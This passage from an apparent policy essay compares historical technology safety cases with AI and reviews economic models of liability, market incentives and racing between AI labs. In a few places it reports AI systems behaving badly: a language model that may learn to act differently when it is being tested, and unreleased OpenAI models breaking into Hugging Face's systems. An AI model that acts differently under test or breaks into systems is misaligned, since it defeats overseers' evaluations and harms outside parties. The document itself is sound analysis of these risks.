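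The deadlines did slip. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first refused the companies a delay, then granted one year after a court ordered it to reconsider. Congress added several more years, so the limits set for 1975 took full effect only in 1980 and 1981. The companies were right that they needed more time, but most of their other claims were wrong. By the EPA's estimate, new cars now emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

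### The commercial internet

The US government paid for the research behind the internet, and companies took over its main American network in 1995. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. The *Framework* asked governments to avoid undue restrictions and encouraged industry to regulate itself on matters such as privacy. A 1996 law already protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. This is the closest of the six cases to current American policy on AI.

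The policy helped produce some of the most valuable companies in history. They were also quite good at solving security problems that cost them money. Netscape developed encryption for web pages in the mid-1990s, when few people would have typed a card number into an unprotected page. Banks worked hard to catch online fraud, partly because a federal law from the 1970s limited cardholders' losses to $50 and left businesses with most of the loss.

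Self-regulation worked less well for privacy, because users bore the losses. In 2000 the FTC found that only 20% of a sample of busy websites even partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles. The agency decided self-regulation alone was not enough and asked Congress for a law, but Congress has never passed a general one. In 2017 hackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, most of whom had never chosen to deal with the company.

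### Who did what

The table covers unintended losses only, so it leaves out the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom the bomb killed by design.

| Case | Set the goal | Found the technical solution | Bore the losses | Could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Companies at first, then government safety standards from 1926 | Manufacturers, with state laboratories | Crews and passengers, and airlines through lost business | Government, by withdrawing a licence or certificate |
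| Manhattan Project and after | The president, with a few physicists judging the risk of ignition | Scientists working for the state | Workers and people near test sites | The president and the army, later the Atomic Energy Commission |
| Apollo | The president and Congress | NASA and its contractors | Astronauts and taxpayers | NASA, or Congress by withholding money |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, then the NIH | Scientists | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Scientists by agreement, the NIH through its grants, a city council |
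| Car emissions | Congress | Car makers and their suppliers | People who breathed the air, then car makers and buyers | The EPA, by refusing to certify a model for sale |
| Commercial internet | Mostly companies, under a White House policy | Companies, building on public research | Users | Nobody, for the network as a whole |

LeCun is right about the third column. In every case people with technical expertise found the solution, and no legislature could have designed a hatch or a catalytic converter. But the second column is evidence against leaving everything to developers. The internet is the only case in which profit-making companies kept deciding for decades how much harm to other people was acceptable. They handled card fraud well, where they bore most of the losses themselves, but they handled privacy badly.

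It also mattered who could stop the work. The British government grounded the Comet after the airline had resumed flights too early, and the EPA could keep a car that polluted too much off the market. The record is mixed where the builders held this power themselves. NASA stopped after the fire but later launched *Challenger*, and the biologists stopped before anything had gone wrong.

The pattern supports letting developers choose the method while someone else sets the acceptable risk and can stop the work. This support is weaker than it looks, because engineers were improving planes and cars anyway, and nobody can know what would have happened in the 1930s without the Air Commerce Act. The cases do show that safety doesn't have to come second. The ignition calculation and the 1974 moratorium came before any accident, and Congress set its emissions limits before any car could meet them.

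### Which precedents people remember

These six cases were not chosen at random. Aviation, Apollo and the internet come up in arguments about AI because they are famous, and they are famous largely because they worked. Passenger airships also had talented engineers refining them for decades, but they never became safe enough, and the business collapsed after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. People don't cite airships to reassure the public about AI. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun listed writing, the printing press, trains and computers among the things that people had wrongly feared, but a list of mistaken fears can't show how often such fears are right.

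Leaded petrol is a precedent that LeCun does not mention. In 1924 several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning, some after becoming violently deranged. The manufacturer suspended sales, and public health researchers warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US surgeon general found no good grounds for a ban, but it wanted the government to keep studying the question. Instead the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades, and its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, kept concluding that the fuel was safe. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021.

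This case also poses a problem for Hanania's argument. The risk to factory workers became clear quickly, as he would predict. But the much larger harm to everyone else took half a century to establish, because it was spread thinly over millions of people and the companies with the most to lose paid for the studies.

People who fear AI can also be misled by selective examples, because they remember the disasters more than the panics. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years, yet the industry lost the public's trust and grew far more slowly as a result. If the country burned more coal instead, that caution may well have caused more deaths than it prevented.

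Chessen and Martell's article also shows how freely people choose precedents, apparently to suit proposals they already favour. They want any national AI programme to follow Apollo, which was civilian and open, rather than the secretive Manhattan Project, but they don't mention the Apollo 1 fire. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) prefers the Manhattan Project, because it moved fast and because the government could compel companies to cooperate on safety.

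One selection bias in historical precedents cannot be corrected, because people can study them only if humanity has survived. Even if several past technologies had each carried a real chance of killing everyone, the survivors would see no extinctions in the record and might conclude that such fears are always exaggerated. The absence of past disasters is therefore much better evidence about the risk of plane crashes than about the risk of human extinction.

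To do better, someone would have to list technologies when they were new, including those people later abandoned, and record what experts predicted about each. Statistical studies of safety in whole industries come closer to this than a handful of stories.

### How AI differs

Even a fair sample might be a poor guide to AI, which differs from all six cases in important ways, most obviously in speed. The Comet fleet stayed on the ground for months while investigators worked out what had happened. AI developers release new models so often that they may replace one before anybody understands why it failed. Barak compares the change to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade.

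He also points out that aviation safety has a simple measure, since a plane either lands safely or doesn't. A general-purpose model can go wrong in about as many ways as human intelligence can, which is one reason outcome rules are harder to write for AI than for car exhaust.

Tests of AI models are also harder to trust than tests of aircraft. A fuselage in a water tank cracks just as it would in the air, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. The car industry once faced a similar problem. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers from outside the company found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on ordinary drives. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn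 to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer could be fooled.

An experimental plane mostly threatens its test pilot, but OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems before any release. In this respect AI is more like the Manhattan Project, where the gravest danger was in the first test. But the physicists had a theory good enough to calculate the risk, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. Britain could also ground the Comet airliner, whereas no government can withdraw a model from use once its developer has published the weights.

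The state has less leverage over AI companies than it had over most of the people in these cases. It employed the bomb's designers, paid for Apollo and funded the biologists, so it could enforce its wishes through contracts and grants. Frontier developers raise most of their money from investors and customers. A government that wants to limit what they do will usually need a law, as it did with the car makers.

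Some of the differences should make AI easier to fix. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight for every user, whereas a car maker has to recall each car. The developer can also run thousands of tests cheaply and record everything the model does. Zuckerberg argues in his August letter that AI strengthens defenders too, and notes that companies handling incidents such as the one at Hugging Face have used widely available models to patch their systems. These advantages speed up repairs only after somebody notices the problem, and Anthropic missed its models' first break-in for months.

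## What economic theory predicts about safety spending

Suppose an AI developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) from $1 billion to $500 million. That reduction is ten times the safeguard's price, so the public would want the developer to buy it.

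Now suppose that the developer is worth $5 billion. If the disaster happens, the victims can recover at most that amount. The company's own expected loss is therefore 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, and the safeguard would reduce this to $25 million. A company that cares only about profit will not spend $50 million on the safeguard to save $25 million, even if the law makes it liable for every dollar of harm.

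### Harm larger than the company

This is the judgment-proof problem. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the theory in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He wrote that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

Liability works well when the injurer can pay. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident would cost its victims 100. With no precautions, the chance of an accident is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Moderate care is best for society because the cost of care plus the expected harm comes to 13, compared with 15 for no care and 14 for high care. An injurer who must pay for all the harm faces these totals and chooses moderate care, while one who pays for none of it takes no care.

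In the same example, an injurer's wealth affects how much care they take. Someone with only 50 to lose expects to lose 7.5 without precautions. Moderate care would reduce the expected loss to 5 but cost 3, for a total of 8, so this person takes no care. Moderate care is worth its cost only to an injurer with more than 60 to lose.

In the AI example, the developer would need to be worth more than $10 billion before the safeguard paid for itself. OpenAI, valued at roughly $1.4 trillion, would buy it. This agrees with Trout's finding that the biggest developers could survive a $20 billion bill. But even a company of OpenAI's size would have too little incentive to prevent a much larger harm. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that cost the world $20 trillion, halving that chance would be worth $100 billion to the public but at most $7 billion to the shareholders of a $1.4 trillion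 company.

Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this effect. Besides skimping on precautions, companies may take on projects that aren't worth the risk at all. Shavell imagined an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The plant might not be worth the risk even with the best precautions, but the company builds it anyway because others bear most of the risk. Similarly, an AI developer might train a model that nobody should train yet.

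*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that how much a company neglects safety also depends on what the precaution does. Suppose the $50 million safeguard left the chance of disaster at 1% but cut the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion. It would still save the public $500 million in expectation, but the $5 billion developer would gain nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. A company in this position has especially little reason to pay for measures that limit a disaster already under way, such as a reliable way to shut down a runaway model.

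A developer's wealth does not give it a reason to spend on safety if victims cannot prove who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* distinguishes limited assets, which cap what an injurer pays, from the chance of escaping liability, which reduces its expected payment proportionally. Suppose a developer could pay $100 billion, but its victims could hold it liable only one time in 20. The original safeguard would save it a twentieth of $500 million, or $25 million, so it would decline the safeguard, as the poorer company did. For the richest AI developers, escaping liability is probably a more serious problem than limited assets, because it is often hard to trace harm to a particular model.

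Switching to a negligence rule can help, because a company that took proper care pays nothing. Taking care then removes the whole liability instead of only making it less likely. If a court would accept the safeguard as proper care, any developer worth more than $5 billion would buy it, instead of only those worth more than $10 billion. But the court has to know what proper care is, and the AI industry has few established precautions. Shavell also showed that judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, which is why proposals to use insurers as regulators make cover compulsory.

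### Customers who pay for safer models

A developer may invest in safety without the threat of a lawsuit if its customers will pay more for a safer product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays a penalty or its reputation suffers. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes because that chatbot is worth more to the agency.

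The agencies can also train the chatbot further on their own data. In Tsoy's model they generally do more of this than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each agency hopes to take business from the others. Competition between users of AI can therefore be good for safety, but if it reduces profits too much, the agencies have less to gain from investing.

The provider may still invest too little, because it gets only part of the benefit. It trains the model first and then negotiates fees separately with each agency. Suppose $6 million of extra safety training would be worth $10 million to the agencies together, and the provider could capture half of that in higher fees. It would spend $6 million to earn $5 million, so it wouldn't do the training. The agencies would be better off sharing the cost, but no single agency has a reason to pay for training that also helps its rivals.

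Underinvestment in safety by the provider matters less when the agencies make up the shortfall with their own training, although each then pays for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the provider has enough customers, it may do all the safety training itself, because the same improvement raises the fees it can charge each customer. If it then underinvests, they all get a less safe model.

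Tsoy also finds that moving part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider would change only the fees, because the provider would pass the cost on. Adding new liability would usually increase safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. A minimum safety standard would also increase safety spending, but a very strict one might lead the agencies to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

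Tsoy explicitly leaves catastrophes out of the model and considers only smaller errors, which become less frequent in a predictable way as developers add training data. This is reasonable for a model of the chatbot market, but it means the encouraging half of the result doesn't carry over to the harms that worry people most. The market rewards safety in this model because the business that pays for the AI also bears the losses from its mistakes. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's hacking test and could not have paid for a safer one. A travel agency would pay very little extra for a chatbot that was less likely to help somebody start a pandemic, since nearly all the harm would fall on other people. A developer's good record on everyday errors is therefore weak evidence that it spends enough on preventing disasters.

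### Two firms and a shared disaster

The analysis so far assumes that developers don't worry about a rival getting ahead. Economists have modelled races since the late 1970s, when they began studying companies that compete for a patent. In those early models, the worst outcome for a company was losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, added the possibility of disaster. Each AI team in the model decides once how much safety to give up for speed. More teams or more hostility between them can make disaster more likely and, surprisingly, so can better information about one another's abilities.

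Real companies can change their plans as they watch each other, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to top speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at top speed. There is no risk of disaster unless at least one firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If that happens, a disaster can occur at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Before any disaster, a firm earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does.

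Racing means developing AI at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, safety advances at half of top speed. Each unit of progress in a firm's own AI raises its profits by 2, and each unit of progress by its rival lowers them by 1. A firm that switches from pacing to racing makes an extra half-unit of progress per period, so its profits grow by an extra 1 per period if its rival's speed stays the same. If both firms switch, each firm's profits grow by only an extra 0.5 per period, because its rival's additional progress offsets half of the gain.

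Each firm weighs this extra growth against the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while they race:

- **Hazard below 0.5.** Both firms gain more from racing together than they lose through the risk of disaster. They race, and a promise to pace forever would not hold, because either firm would profit from breaking it.
- **Hazard between 0.5 and 1.** Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if one races, the other does best to race as well, so they may end up doing either.
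- **Hazard above 1.** Racing costs a firm more than it gains even when its rival races. Of the two patterns, only pacing survives.

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where safety advances at a fraction *g* of top speed, and *α* and *β* are the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's progress on the firm's profit. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

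The middle case is the most hopeful for people who want developers to solve the problem themselves. Each firm finds pacing worthwhile without a regulator if it is confident enough that the other will pace too. The loss from slowing down alone can be small. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leading firm that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. Even that loss is enough to make it race. The four chief executives who called for a slower pace may be in this position.

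The low-hazard case is more worrying than it sounds because the firms count only their own lost profits, so a hazard that seems low to them could be far too high for everyone else. They would race, and neither would want an agreement to stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the losses to society would find it easier to pace.

The high-hazard case is less reassuring than it seems, for two reasons. First, if AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader may do better to keep racing than to wait for safety to catch up, even though it would have paced itself from a better starting point. Second, both firms in the model know the hazard, whereas real developers disagree about it. A developer that wrongly believed the hazard was low would race, putting the others at risk too.

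### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Developers often use a model internally for some time before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If both firms have promised to go at half speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly goes at top speed will be three months of top-speed work ahead by the time its rival notices. The rival can retaliate by going at top speed too, but it can't go any faster than that, so it can't close the gap.

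Retaliation comes too late to deter much, and a longer delay makes it a weaker deterrent. Pacing fails when the hazard is low and can last when it is high, whatever the delay. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing can last only if the delay is shorter than a critical length.

This is a good argument for the first step of Amodei's plan, which would give outside evaluators ongoing access to every developer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest much the same remedy and name METR as an example. The remedy works only if evaluators can tell rival developers at least the outline of what they find. The Accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which does not reassure competitors.

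Information made the race more dangerous in the 2016 model, but it supports restraint in the newer one, probably because firms there can respond to what they learn by slowing down together or punishing a firm that cheats. This assumption seems more realistic, since AI companies compete for years.

Another assumption, that a hidden model can't do harm until its developer releases it, seems less plausible. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If hidden models can do harm before release, cheating is probably a little less attractive to the developer that cheats, but it is much worse for everyone else.

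### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates dates and probabilities for the race between AI labs. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers several labs during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that devotes less finishes later, but safety research has more time to reduce the danger at each stage. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

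How much danger must a month of delay remove before a lab will accept it? Gan calls this amount the lab's hurdle. It depends on the number of labs *N*, the monthly discount rate *r*, the advantage of being early *κ* (kappa), and the prize's share of the industry's total value *π*. In the main example, there are three labs, *r* is 0.25%, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is 0.5. One lab's reasoning goes like this:

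1. **Waiting costs money.** Profits that arrive a month later are worth slightly less, so the delay costs *r*, or 0.25% of the lab's expected payoff.
2. **Waiting lowers the odds.** Three equal labs each have a one in three chance of the prize. Finishing a month late lowers a lab's chance by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*², or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is half of the industry's value and the lab expects to get a third of that value, so the loss comes to *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, or 2.5% of its expected payoff.
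3. **Most of the danger comes from the other labs.** Each lab causes one *N*th of the total. If a month of delay by everybody would remove an amount of danger *V*, a month of delay by one lab removes only *V*/*N*.

The lab accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs, that is, if *V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

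With Gan's numbers, this is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a rule that delays every lab equally, no lab's odds change and the whole of *V* counts, so the hurdle is *r*, or 0.25%. If a month of delay would remove 5%, for example, the three labs would accept a rule that delayed them all, but none would wait alone.

These percentages measure cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period. Subtracting one percentage point from it lowers the probability of catastrophe by nearly one percentage point when that probability is small, but by only about a quarter of a point when it is 75%.

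The difference between the hurdles has a large effect on how fast the labs go:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may delay the end by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs choose separately, but finishing early does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
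| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule with no limit is close to a halt in capability research. It is the pace that would maximise the three labs' own joint payoff, not the one a cautious public would choose. That payoff excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits customers would get from having better AI sooner. In the model, the labs would therefore want to go almost four times slower for purely selfish reasons if they could bind one another.

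Liability could close part of the gap. If each lab bore the full cost of the danger it added, while still competing for the prize, its hurdle would fall to 2.75% and the probability of catastrophe to 33%. Reducing that probability much further would require a common rule on speed, or another measure that removed the advantage of finishing first.

### Restraint by one lab, open source and the Accord

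If one of the three labs alone slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals also slow, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same restraint would achieve if it bound every lab. If the lab slows less, to 10%, the probability falls only to 68%.

An 18-point fall would be well worth having, so the model leaves a case for voluntary restraint, but it also supports Amodei's claim that a rule for everybody would achieve much more. Rivals might instead respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up. Gan shows that with three labs, this happens after a small slowdown by one of them if the prize is worth less than three times what a lab keeps without it.

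The most surprising result is that open source would lower the hurdle to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule, without anyone having to enforce a limit on speed. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry for the prize. Each lab's research would also move every other lab forward, so each would take into account all of the danger its research added.

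Gan lists several ways reality falls short of this ideal case. A lab that publishes late gets a head start, a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can read whatever the others publish. Gan's model also leaves out criminals and terrorists, who might use the findings. It therefore offers little support for releasing model weights, which is what people usually mean by open-source AI. Releasing weights lets anyone run an AI model but doesn't necessarily reveal how to build the next one.

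The Accord does not slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed and every lab still faces the 8.3% hurdle. Turning its four layers into law would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

Audits could also reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The reduction would be larger, but labs would respond by racing harder, spending 75% of their computing power on capabilities instead of 50%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would lower the probability to about 4%. A 21-point reduction would still be impressive for a voluntary agreement. The main problem is that the Accord does not require labs to increase safety research at all.

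A lab can sometimes do more safety research without slowing its capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a single lab under a regulator and finds that the lab could take the computing power for safety from customers. Customers would give up services worth about two average months of the takeoff period, mostly early on. No new capability would arrive later, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. A lab in a race, however, might find it hard to offer worse service than its rivals.

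### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example and are not predictions. The example is by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also supplied the number of labs. Gan assumed the discount rate and the size of the prize. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set *κ* at the value that would make them do so.

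The model assumes that labs race and calculates how strong the reward for being early would have to be to explain the race, so the 8.3% is not independent evidence that they do. In the model, a one-year lead would have to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. This seems plausible for a market in which customers can switch to a better AI model later, but nobody has measured it. The assumption about computing power may, if anything, be too low. The companion paper cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers.

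The speed of the race depends heavily on these inputs. If being early mattered half as much, the takeoff period would last 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, the period would last less than 15 months and the probability would be 81%. With two labs, the period would last about 28 months and the probability would be 53%. Adding a fourth lab would have the same effect as doubling *κ*. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 6% in all these cases, because the contest for the prize doesn't affect either figure.

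The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75% and adjusts *κ* so that the labs still spend half their computing power on capabilities. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7%, about seven times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. A common rule would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

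At probabilities below about 12%, the model cannot account for labs limiting research to half of their computing power. The danger would be so small that they would devote more than half to research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers report typical estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the model should use the probability for a race at full speed, which should be higher than these general estimates. That seems right, though it is hard to say how much higher.

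The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. In the main example, a year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, a slower pace would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and neither the racing labs nor a common rule would slow development at all. Amodei's case for pacing depends on a similar assumption, so anyone who expects researchers to learn very little from extra time has a good reason to reject his case.

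The direction of the main result is much more robust than its size. With two or more labs, *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* is always larger than *r*. As long as a month of delay is worth more when research is going faster, labs that choose their speeds separately will go faster than they would if they chose jointly.

### Which harms developers have a reason to prevent

Economic theory predicts that developers will deal with most of the harm that falls on their own customers. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will complain, ask for a discount or change supplier. The developer may still spend somewhat less on preventing this than its customers would like, but the risk of losing revenue gives it a reason to spend more.

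A developer has a strong commercial reason to keep its model's weights, its most valuable secret, from competitors. But it would bear little of the further harm if a terrorist stole and used them. It will therefore tend to protect the weights as well as a company protects a trade secret, which may not be as well as a government would protect a weapon.

A developer's incentive to prevent harm to outsiders depends on the law. Liability handles harms like the break-in at Hugging Face well, because everybody knows who caused it and OpenAI could easily afford the damages. A developer that had to pay for every such accident would have roughly the right incentive to prevent them, without a regulator telling it how. American law often requires developers to pay less than that, and when they aren't liable, their only incentive is to protect their reputation.

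Economic theory predicts that developers will spend too little on preventing harms that exceed what the developers are worth or that nobody can trace to them. It also predicts that they will not slow down enough on their own when they share the risk of a catastrophe with their rivals. An engineered pandemic could involve all of these problems at once. Better technical knowledge does not solve them, because a developer that knows the exact probability of disaster will still leave other people's losses out of its decisions.

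All of these models assume that companies care only about profit, which is too cynical about some of the people who run them. Executives would die in a catastrophe that killed everybody, and several appear to be sincerely afraid of one, so they may spend more on safety than the models predict. But even an executive determined to survive is counting only their own life, or their family's, while the public would count eight billion lives. An executive who gives up profits for safety may also have less money to spend on the next AI model than a rival who doesn't.

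## What happened to safety in other industries

If companies care mainly about profit, we would expect them to protect their own property well, their customers fairly well and strangers badly. Economists have tested this in several older industries by counting accidents, fires, leaks and broken rules, often comparing the counts before and after a change in what a company stood to lose. Most of the results fit this prediction, but a few do not. Nearly all of these companies had to obey some safety laws, so the studies can't show how companies would behave without any.

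### Reactors that lose money when they stop

In the late 1990s, many American states began to open their electricity markets to competition. About half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at the market price. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved, although some people had worried that the new owners would neglect it to make a quick profit.

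Catherine Hausman, an economist, compared reactors that were sold with reactors that were not, before and after the sales. The version in her doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors. After a sale, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by an estimated 17%, fires by 46%, serious enforcement actions by 35% and workers' total radiation exposure by 25%. Each estimate is imprecise, but all four are decreases, and a rise of more than about 6% in shutdowns or enforcement actions is unlikely. The new owners also ran their reactors for more of the year, which gave faults more chances to occur. After adjusting for the extra running time, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 28%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

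The likely reason is money. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner loses a great deal in sales when it sits idle. A regulated utility could often recover that loss from its customers, but the new owners could not, so they had more reason to keep their reactors running. One of them, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another on the company jet to fix a generator. Maintenance that keeps a reactor running often makes it safer too.

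Hausman's study is some of the best evidence that companies will look after safety for their own reasons. It doesn't support removing safety rules, because the states deregulated only prices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its inspectors and its power to close a reactor. Hausman could also measure only smaller events, because meltdowns are so rare. Federal law limits what an owner must pay after a meltdown, so owners have much less reason to fix a fault that raises the risk of a meltdown but doesn't interrupt the power supply.

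AI developers also lose money when their service goes down, and some of the work that prevents outages, such as securing servers, protects outsiders too. But teaching a model to refuse questions about pathogens doesn't help keep it online, and the refusals annoy some paying customers.

### Passengers and brakemen

Airlines have even more reason to be careful than power companies. A crash destroys the plane and frightens away passengers, who can choose another airline, whereas people who buy electricity can't tell which power station it came from. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the MIT economist Nancy Rose analyzed data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, and that this pattern was stronger among the smaller airlines.

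An airline that is short of money may put off maintenance, and one close to bankruptcy has little left to lose in a crash. Poor management could also cause both financial losses and accidents. Either way, wanting to avoid a crash did not make all airlines equally careful, even under federal safety rules. If AI developers are similar, a developer that is running out of money needs the closest scrutiny.

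Nineteenth-century American railways protected their passengers much better than their workers. In 1869 George Westinghouse patented an air brake that let the driver brake every car at once, and within about 20 years most passenger trains had one. On freight trains, brakemen still ran along the roofs to turn brake wheels by hand. To join two cars, a worker stood between them and guided a metal link into place as they came together. The Interstate Commerce Commission counted more than 400 railway workers killed and over 11,000 injured in coupling accidents in the year to June 1893.

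A crushed brakeman cost a railway far less than a wrecked passenger train, which brought lawsuits and terrible publicity. This was partly because courts often held that workers had accepted the ordinary dangers of the job. The railways also had technical reasons for delay. Air brakes worked poorly on long freight trains until Westinghouse improved them in the late 1880s. Eli Janney had patented an automatic coupler in 1873, but freight cars moved between companies' lines, so a railway that bought Janney's couplers still had to send workers between the cars until other railways bought them too. In 1887 the industry's association of car builders chose Janney's design as the standard, but it could not make anyone buy it, and in 1893 most freight cars still lacked automatic couplers.

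The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory on interstate trains. It also stopped railways from arguing that a worker hurt by illegal equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job. After extensions, the railways had until August 1900 to comply. Within a decade of the Act, yearly deaths from coupling had fallen by more than half, although the railways employed many more people. The industry's own engineers had already solved the problem and agreed on a standard, so they needed the law mainly to make every company adopt it at about the same time.

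### One promise to workers and neighbours

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental commitments, and required every member to adopt it.

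Members agreed to more than 100 practices, such as continually reducing waste, but each company decided how much to reduce and graded its own progress, with no outside check required. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the association expelled no one for poor performance in the programme's early years, and that a board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Accord's signatories also set their own standards, but they promised to bring in an outside auditor.

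Responsible Care probably made workers safer. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants had serious accidents more often than others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, but they were also larger and dirtier, so they may have been more dangerous to begin with. To estimate what would have happened without the programme, the study looked at companies that had to cut hazardous air pollution anyway, because they could join at little extra cost and the pollution rules should not have affected accidents directly. On this method, membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

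The true effect is hard to estimate because there were only 304 accidents that counted, meaning those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that even the large estimate passes only a lenient test of statistical significance, and that the programme had no clear effect on fatal accidents.

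People who lived near the plants benefited less, if at all. King and Lenox tracked toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was and adjusting for each plant's size and products. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. None of the tests showed that members improved faster. King and Lenox are still cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, because one test found no statistically significant difference. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

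A voluntary programme can go wrong because companies with bad records have the most to gain from joining, members can enjoy the good publicity without doing the work, and each can rely on the others' efforts. Lenox (2004) discusses these problems in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

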